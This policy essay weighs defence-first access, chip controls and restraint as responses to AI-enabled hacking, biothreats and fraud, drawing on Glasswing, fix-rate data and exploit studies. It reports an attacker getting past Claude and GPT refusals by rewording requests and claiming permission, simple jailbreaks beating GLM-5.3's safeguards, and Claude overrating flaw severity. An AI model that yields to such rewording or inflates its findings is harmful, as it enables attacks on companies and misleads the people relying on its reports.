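Defenders can send out a software update overnight, but not a cure. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology because cures take a long time to develop and a pathogen multiplies in the meantime. If cases double every five days, a delay of 50 days means about a thousand times as many cases.

Compute speeds up only part of the response. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between, so an instant design would have saved only a few days. AI could save more time by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials, or by helping to design drugs in advance that work against many viruses. People would still have to test, manufacture and distribute these products.

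Attackers have physical work to do too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. But the evidence on how much AI helps novices in practice is mixed, and an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out difficult procedures. These requirements give defenders a chance to stop an attack before anyone is infected. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences.

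Attackers may not be far behind in specialised tools either. In a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source. A defender with far more compute may therefore have little advantage at the design stage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests that vaccines can't cover every weak point, because nobody can prepare one for each pathogen that someone might design. Cleaner indoor air would protect people against many airborne pathogens at once, including unknown ones. Cleaning the air would depend far more on building work and equipment than on compute, so a country without a lead in AI could do it just as well.

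### Fraud and influence

Fraud and propaganda exploit people's judgement, which defenders can't patch as they can software. More compute makes models more persuasive, but only slowly. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, each tenfold increase in training compute raised persuasiveness by about 1.8 percentage points. On that trend, a defender with a thousand times the attacker's training compute would have an advantage of only about 5.4 points. The defender would also rarely get to use that advantage, because someone on the phone to a fraudster isn't talking to the defender's model.

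Models can correct false beliefs when people talk to them. In an experiment with 2,190 people, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the participants had volunteered, and someone who trusts a conspiracy theorist may not want to discuss the theory with a chatbot. Other defences look weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that labels on AI-generated content have not reduced its influence, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive.

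A persuasive model doesn't guarantee a successful campaign. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and only about 1% of the content that social media users or companies flag as misleading is AI-generated. Defenders can therefore do more about distribution than about persuasion. A social media company can use AI to find and close networks of fake accounts, and a bank can hold an unusual payment until it has checked with the customer. Both defences benefit from compute but depend more on access to the accounts and payments.

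### When a lead in compute protects people

A lead in compute protects people only if defenders can find the weakness by searching, because searching is the work that more compute speeds up. Copying the remedy must also take little compute, or defenders will have to divide their lead among everyone who needs a copy. And people must have the remedy in place before the attack.

| Target | Can a search find the weakness? | Is the remedy cheap to copy? | Is it in place in time? |
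|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly updated software | yes | yes | often |
| Old industrial systems | yes | sometimes | often not |
| People exposed to a new pathogen | partly | no | only with preparation |
| People targeted by fraud or propaganda | rarely | rarely | rarely |

Defenders have little time even when software is regularly updated. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. By Mosk's figures, the Glasswing organisations typically took about 109 days to fix flaws it reported before they had access to Mythos Preview, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days. Suppose an open-weight model as good as the defenders' arrives four or five months after they get theirs. If they find a flaw on the first day and fix it at the usual pace, their customers have between two and six weeks to install the fix before attackers get the model. If they find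 it more than six weeks in, it will typically still be unfixed when attackers get the model. Software makers can fix their most dangerous flaws much faster than this, but only if they can identify them among thousands of others.

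## Defensive programmes run on governable compute

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to their best models for finding software flaws before attackers could get models as good. This was close to what Sastry and colleagues had recommended. Both companies run these models in data centres and never hand over the weights, so they can control who uses them.

### Who got access

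Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven other organisations as partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. Most of them make software or equipment that many others rely on. Anthropic gave the partners access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained in May that this was because no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. By then the project had about 50 partners. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

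OpenAI had announced its own programme two months before Glasswing, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic picked its partners, while OpenAI let people apply. Applicants who prove their identity get models that refuse fewer security tasks, and OpenAI monitors what they do. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's reasoning, according to SecurityBrief, is that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) adds that access should increase with trust.

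A source told Axios that government bodies go through the same checks as companies (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI later promised to extend the programme to federal, state and local agencies, including public health systems and local infrastructure (*OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, Infosecurity Magazine).

Few small organisations have the staff to use such a model themselves. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies build the less restricted GPT-5.5 into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A hospital could then benefit through a supplier it already pays. This would partly help the trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about, though someone still has to install what the supplier recommends.

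The two approaches have since moved closer together. Anthropic now has a verification programme for security professionals who want to use its public models without some of the safeguards, and OpenAI has become more selective with its strongest models. On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a security model that only a select group of approved customers could use at first (OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical" on its scale, one level above its predecessor (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026)).

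### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Within a month, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them serious. Mythos Preview also helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had broken into a customer's email account.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published more about its results than most. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made about 14 months' worth of security fixes in 30 days. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing that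 defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better models and partly to Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering out false reports. Serious flaws remained after half a year of intensive repairs, even though Firefox is one of the best-maintained programs in the world. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger model, had found 81 more flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity.

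Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public count of the results. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
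|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Still outstanding | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if they took on no new ones. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unfixed more than five months later.

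The true fix rate is probably somewhat higher. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and some of these don't need a fix. Maintainers responded faster to serious flaws, and by 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported, or 14%.

But the reported flaws are only a fraction of the 37,966 candidates the models had flagged by November. Outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real, but fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had gone on to maintainers by that route. For each candidate, someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already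 getting so many poor AI-written reports from other people.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic also sells, customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic doesn't give their severity, so the number is not directly comparable with the open-source figures. Still, it suggests that a weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one if its users can make the repairs themselves. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the repairs.

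OpenAI has tried to automate more of the repair work. *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes its system for finding and patching flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones. In one run, the system confirmed 948 flaws that let someone with a limited account take full control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. With the same set-up, an earlier, weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited only 166 flaws.

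Maintainers still have to review those 948 patches. The low cost also helps whoever gets a comparable model next, and an attacker can stop after finding one exploitable flaw.

### Whether the figures are reliable

Most of these numbers come from the companies that sell the models. Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests it does, but Mozilla improved its methods at the same time.

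Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, because the details would help attackers. It publishes a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters calculated from the text. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding by the time the hash appeared, but not that the flaw was serious. The dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

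In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public records about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic's headline count was 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Another 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so some of the delay in reporting had wasted people's work.

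Garrity also found that Claude overstated how serious the flaws were. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's figures for May show a similar pattern, with reviewers confirming only 62% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical. The headline totals of "serious" flaws are therefore probably too high wherever they rely on the model's judgement, but hundreds of confirmed serious flaws remain even after a large reduction.

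### Weaknesses removed before anyone depends on the code

Flaws in a cryptographic method are easiest to fix before anyone uses it. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which show who sent a message or a software update. It was a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so an attack that should take 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 2⁶⁴.

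The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the weakness in HAWK. Its designers withdrew the method the next day, and no one had to install a fix because no one had deployed it. If attackers had found the weakness first and kept it secret, HAWK might have ended up in millions of devices.

At the cloud price of $5.60 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100,000 would rent about 300 H100s for 60 hours, which is well under half the threshold in the November rule on rented compute. Chip controls would not have stopped an attacker with a comparable model from doing the same work, and Anthropic's advantage was that it had the model first.

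Defenders can also try to prove that a whole class of flaws is absent. A mathematical proof can cover every input of a given kind, not just the ones somebody tested. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. In some cases Claude had to repair the code first. A separate program checks every step of each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

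Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. But the comparison makes the gain look larger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires. One of the new proofs is useful but much narrower. It shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided that they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size.

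A proof guarantees only the specified property, under the assumed conditions. A library with no memory errors can still accept a forged password. The proof may also fail to hold on a real machine if the chip or the compiler doesn't behave as assumed. And when a programmer changes the code, someone has to check the proof again or write a new one.

Proofs keep their value when attackers get better models, which is a large advantage over searching for flaws one at a time. If a library has no memory errors under the stated conditions, even a much stronger model won't find one under those conditions. A few months of exclusive access could therefore produce lasting protection, at least for software whose users install the proven version.

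### Much less of this in biosecurity

There is far less work of this kind in biosecurity. In one of the closest examples, published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, entirely on computers. They found that the software that DNA companies use to screen orders missed many of these versions. They told the software's makers privately, helped to improve it and published only afterwards. The improved software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

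The order of events was the same as in Glasswing, but the project used openly available design tools, so it didn't depend on a restricted model or an unusual amount of compute. The remedy was quick to put into practice because it was software, whereas an AI company can't distribute vaccines or cleaner air through a trusted-access programme.

### Getting fixes installed

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so attackers can often study a fix in the published code before users receive it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 such fixes and found a median of 19 days between a fix's publication and the release that included it. That is fast for the industry, and Firefox downloads updates automatically.

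Even so, it was slow enough to be dangerous. Anthropic had Mythos Preview try to build attacks from the 18 repairs, and the model succeeded with eight. It also built eight attacks from 21 Windows repairs, although Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code. The slowest of those took less than six hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Attackers could not download a model this good at that time, but by the autumn they could. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the same kind of task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in August. Using only information available when each version came out, the model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Someone could have had files stolen from their computer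 just by visiting a malicious page.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, much of it for building a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay far more for the first attack than for later ones. The researchers spent about the same amount on Google Chrome and failed. They don't claim to know whether open-weight models favour attackers overall.

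None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, refused the work. The researchers described it as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Although anyone can download the model, these attacks ran on hosted services, where the operators could have stopped them. Governable compute protects against misuse only if operators look for it and can recognise it.

Software makers should leave less time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but that may not be enough. If a fix appears in the public code the day after a release, users wait six more days for it. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to develop an attack would have at least four days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and move them more quickly from test versions to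 the main release.

When open-source projects keep fixes private, fewer outsiders can check them before release. Secrecy is also only a partial remedy, because attackers can compare the old and new programs once an update is out. The Windows results show that AI can do this without the source code.

Installing an update can take much longer than releasing it. Firefox users only have to restart the browser, but a company's IT staff often have to test an update first and may have to shut systems down to apply it. Anthropic counts an open-source flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, but every product that contains the library then needs its own update. The 629 fixes therefore protect fewer people than readers might assume.

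### The dispute over access

GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, had already provoked an argument about restriction in June. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had been wary of hosted models because the companies keep logs, which could later expose the attackers' methods and targets. With GLM-5.2, Saxe argues, they could work unseen on eight H200s in a warehouse. Eight H200s have about 1% of the combined processing performance at which the November rule on rented compute begins to apply.

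Saxe, a security researcher, complains that defenders were being denied Mythos, which ran on private servers under constant supervision. Saxe would make AI as widely available as possible to defenders and their suppliers, even if some attackers also got access to hosted models.

One team investigating a break-in had the problem Saxe describes. It needed to analyse large volumes of real attack commands, but the hosted models refused because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, which did the analysis, according to an account Willison quotes. OpenAI's verification scheme is meant to prevent such refusals, but investigators must be approved before an emergency starts.

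Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren, who writes about cybersecurity for *Lawfare*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The man was not very skilled and often gave the models only vague instructions. The two models flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and claimed to have permission.

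This is good evidence that safeguards on public models do little to stop routine hacking. It is less relevant to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because it could find and exploit unknown flaws. Uren acknowledges that the open-weight models of the time were weaker at this. The debate was not yet moot in June, because defenders still had a lead in finding and exploiting such flaws.

Anthropic replies that the lead was always going to be temporary. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing gave trusted defenders a head start, and that models with similar abilities have now arrived. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox study independently supports the claim that attackers can now use a dangerous model.

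Defenders' head start lasted a little under five months. Axios reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back its weights for another two weeks while it worked on safety. During the head start, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, so attackers with the new model can no longer use them against anyone with an up-to-date browser. In open-source software, Anthropic's headline count was only 421 fixes out of some 26,000 candidate flaws at around the time the head start ended.

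Wider access to Mythos Preview would have helped some defenders but not others. Companies with programmers ready to repair their own code could have used it in April, and those left out of Glasswing lost several months. Volunteer maintainers needed help with repairs, and more people searching for flaws would mostly have lengthened their queue of reports. A general release would also have given attackers the model while that queue was still growing.

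Access becomes harder to restrict as more organisations join. Even with a short list of partners, unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. OpenAI accepts a similar risk with its larger group of users. Its *Request Daybreak Access* requires applicants to supply extra identification and explain their work, but the company does not expect this to prevent all misuse. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* concludes that Glasswing gains time but does not solve the problem of spreading capabilities. It notes that Anthropic itself says securing critical infrastructure may take years.

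## Defence first, tighter control or restraint

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which defenders got early access to their models. Governments could leave such decisions to companies or adopt a policy of their own. There are four main candidates:

- defence first: paying for protective work on governable compute and giving defenders the best models early
- tighter control over chips
- restraint: an agreement that nobody trains catastrophically dangerous models
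- openness with safeguards: publishing weights, but removing the most dangerous knowledge first

### Defence first

A defence-first approach can keep working after control has failed, because an installed fix still protects its users when attackers run a strong model on hardware outside any licensing scheme.

Sastry and colleagues leave open who would choose the protective work and who would pay for it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) offers AI developers a more specific plan, called differential access. Developers would promote low-risk abilities to everyone, even by publishing weights. They would offer riskier abilities only to vetted users, and the riskiest only to a select few. Defenders would get priority at every level. If developers deny access to everyone, including defenders, attackers can still steal a model or use an open-weight one, while defenders have nothing comparable.

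The plan includes four example schemes:

- Many security companies get early access and financial incentives to build products for critical infrastructure.
- A large number of vetted researchers get to use abilities such as writing exploits, under monitoring.
- A small group of trusted organisations tries out new models first, much as in Project Glasswing.
- A government or another owner keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences.

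The first scheme needs public money or some other incentive. In the second and third, the developer makes most of the decisions and probably pays much of the cost. The fourth could put a government in charge of both the model and the budget.

A government would probably protect more people by paying open-source maintainers than by renting more chips. Renting 20,000 H100s for a year at $5.60 per chip-hour would cost about $1 billion. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on the run that produced 948 patches for the Linux kernel, so $1 billion would pay for about 800 runs of that size. But maintainers were fixing only about three a day of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so most of the new patches would sit in a queue.

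One objection is that defence first creates the danger it is meant to guard against, because somebody has to train a model that can break into computers. The usual reply is that others would soon train one anyway. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This is a good reply to anyone who wants one company or country to stop, but it doesn't answer people who want everyone to stop together. Catching up may also take longer than six months, since imitators would no longer have a stronger American model to learn from.

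Theft of the weights is another risk. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which takes 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies and giving fewer partners access, but then fewer defenders benefit.

Early access also gives a few companies a lot of power. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the world can't rely on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure. The repairs reach users everywhere, but the company and its partners choose which software to repair first.

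A government could have outsiders check those choices. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who volunteered for certification would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball designed this for safety standards in general, but such a body could also review who gets access to restricted models.

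The hardest objection to answer is that the same compute can be used for attack. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. If a government runs the programme, its intelligence agencies may want to keep the most useful flaws for themselves. The rules could require the programme to report every flaw to the software's maker by a deadline, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether an agency that works in secret had complied.

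Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can be enough, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. A supporter of defence first could accept this and still want to repair browsers and power grids, but some other policy would have to prevent attackers from obtaining any such technology.

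### Tighter control over chips

Tighter control could give defenders more time and limit how many copies of a model an attacker can run. The simplest way to tighten control is to lower the thresholds at which the rules apply.

Puri tested whether a lower threshold could stop the fraud and disinformation campaigns described earlier without hurting legitimate users. For comparison, Puri measured the compute needed for five ordinary uses of AI:

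- recognising objects for self-driving cars
- predicting protein structures
- transcribing calls to customer service centres
- detecting spam
- training a recommendation system

Each of the five examples of ordinary work needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. With the compute for the protein research alone, someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. Any compute threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop the ordinary work too.

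The November 2026 rule on rented compute applies only above a combined processing performance of 12,000,000. Ten V100s, which would be enough for any of the campaigns, score 20,000. To cover them, the threshold would have to fall to less than a 600th of its present level, and the rule would then also cover any computer with four RTX 4090s.

Puri chose the five uses for variety, so the comparison doesn't show how many businesses a given threshold would affect. It also covers only a few kinds of harm. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate the victims. Ordinary fraud doesn't qualify, and police and banks can deal with much of it after the fact.

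But Puri's problem also arises with more serious attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, fits on eleven H200s. Together, these have about 1.5% of the processing performance at which the rule starts to apply. Many university departments and medium-sized companies could have a use for that much compute.

#### Checking where a chip is

Governments could instead require checks built into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to working. Software that verifies a chip's location is among the closer ones.

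A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds is at most

150 × *t*

kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key or otherwise breaking the chip's security.

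Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough to verify where chips are located, and would cost less than $1 million over several years. This check would not show what a chip is computing or for whom, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

In mid-November, the US Senate was considering whether to include location checks in the annual defence bill. The proposal, called the Chip Security Act, would allow checks through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had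 told him privately that the company could meet it, though Nvidia never put this in writing.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead of location signals, which might give a smuggler time to move chips back before the auditor arrived. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but both points are clear from the bill's text. The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would apparently not cover chips that stay with their current owners.

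#### Checking what a chip does

Besides verifying location, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would use a second processor, added by the manufacturer, to monitor everything passing in and out of the AI chip and count the chip's operations. Both the processor and the chip would sit in a sealed enclosure that disables the chip if someone breaks in.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would let a country prove how much compute it had used to train a particular model. The country could also prove that nobody had trained a model above some limit on a given set of devices, or have the devices block certain kinds of training automatically. But the proof would cover only those devices, so it couldn't rule out a second data centre full of ordinary chips.

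Governments would also have to trust the devices. China and the United States might each suspect a back door in a device the other designed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ.

Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, their chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices would be

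1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For a batch of 100, it would be under 10%. Aarne and Petrie point out that someone trying to evade limits on training would have to tamper with many devices, whereas a thief might need to tamper with only one to extract a model's weights.

Chips already sold are the biggest gap in all these schemes. The H100 has secure hardware that could answer location checks after a software update, but owners could refuse the update. Counting operations securely requires new chips. Existing chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's compute as manufacturers sold new ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share. An untracked cluster of 20,000 H100s could still train a GPT-4-level model however many newer chips existed elsewhere.

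Ansari cites an estimate that new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into sufficiently wide use, or at least five and a half years in total. If the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP after five and a half years. A hundred RTX 5090s could perform that training in about 13 months.

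Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could exempt consumer graphics cards, and they accept that small amounts of other compute would remain outside the system. They are less worried about this because they expect the greatest danger to come from the most powerful models, which need large data centres. On that view, built-in checks are a way to govern those models, and somebody still has to deal with the weaker models that people run elsewhere.

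Some designs would let a government switch chips off remotely. Many countries would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could disable. Requiring several governments to agree before a shutdown might reassure them, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

### Restraint

The case for restraint starts from the difference between training and running a model. To stop a large training run, a government only has to find the data centres big enough for it. Once the model exists, a few chips can run it, so the government would have to watch far more machines.

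Deleting the model would not solve the problem. As Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*, developers spread many copies across their hardware during training and save others along the way. Even an honest company could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy. Sastry and colleagues compare training to enriching uranium, but the comparison fails when weights get out. Anyone who downloads a model's weights already has the product of the whole process, unlike someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb and still needs the uranium.

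Barnett therefore argues that governments should prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. Current models may be close to meeting this broad definition, since METR has concluded that AI help probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress.

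Barnett wants governments to keep the option of imposing a halt, but doesn't call for an immediate one. The paper describes 15 ways they could lose that option and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip owners defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments can't track new production | |
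| Training thresholds | | Distributed training improves; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer reasoning make training compute less important |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody develops one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can survive without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations | Society comes to depend on AI; the United States and China go to war or lose influence over other countries | |

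These grades are Barnett's own judgements. Most of the political problems are reversible or merely difficult, because governments can change their minds, but nobody can make the world forget a better algorithm or recall published weights. Many of the problems also make others worse. For example, better distributed training matters more if governments have lost track of many chips. Barnett thinks that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance and therefore recommends acting early:

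- Governments should track AI chips, require always-on location checks in new ones and encourage small buyers to rent chips instead of owning them.
- They should keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places by controlling exports of the equipment.
- They should fund monitoring methods that can distinguish training from inference and withstand attacks by states.
- They should require AI developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and should protect whistleblowers.
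- The United States and China should begin sharing information, for instance about where their large data centres are.

Barnett describes the cost of these measures as relatively small. It may be small for governments, but it is larger for a university or hospital that wants its own machines because it can't send confidential data to a cloud company.

#### An agreement to stop

Scher and colleagues propose the full halt that Barnett's measures would make possible. Like Barnett, they work at MIRI, and their main fear is that an AI system far more capable than people would escape human control and cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead an international agreement to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

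Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. In 2025, that many cost about $500,000. At 30% of peak speed, such a cluster performs

16 × 0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

It would reach the lower threshold in 24 days but would need almost seven years to reach the upper one, so the limit is low enough to prevent a very large training run at a single unmonitored site. Better algorithms would make the limit less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, then within ten months a year of training on a cluster this size could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run that used today's algorithms.

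The same cluster could already run a very capable model. Eleven H200s calculate about as fast as eleven H100s, so they fall within the limit, and they could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory. The agreement would slow the arrival of more dangerous models, but it would leave today's hacking tools in circulation.

Verification would be difficult because inspectors would need access to military sites that might house AI chips, and governments would have to convince each other that they had no secret research programmes. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under them despite deep distrust, but missiles can't be copied the way a file of model weights can.

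Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall every year until it reached home computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, few enough for governments to interview. The ban would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

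The agreement would require governments to track scientists and monitor computing, and an authoritarian state could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom, because perhaps one to ten people would control it. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

A halt would also deny defenders better models. In computer security this might not matter much, because attackers' models would stop improving too. Defenders could keep using existing models and would eventually repair most of the flaws those models can find. The loss could be greater in medicine, although the agreement would allow AI for narrow, safe purposes. Cheating would be the worst outcome for defenders, because countries that kept the agreement would have only their old models to defend against a stronger one.

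Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement and suggest building up to it in stages. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a similar system in which an international agency could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved, or raise it if stronger models proved safe.

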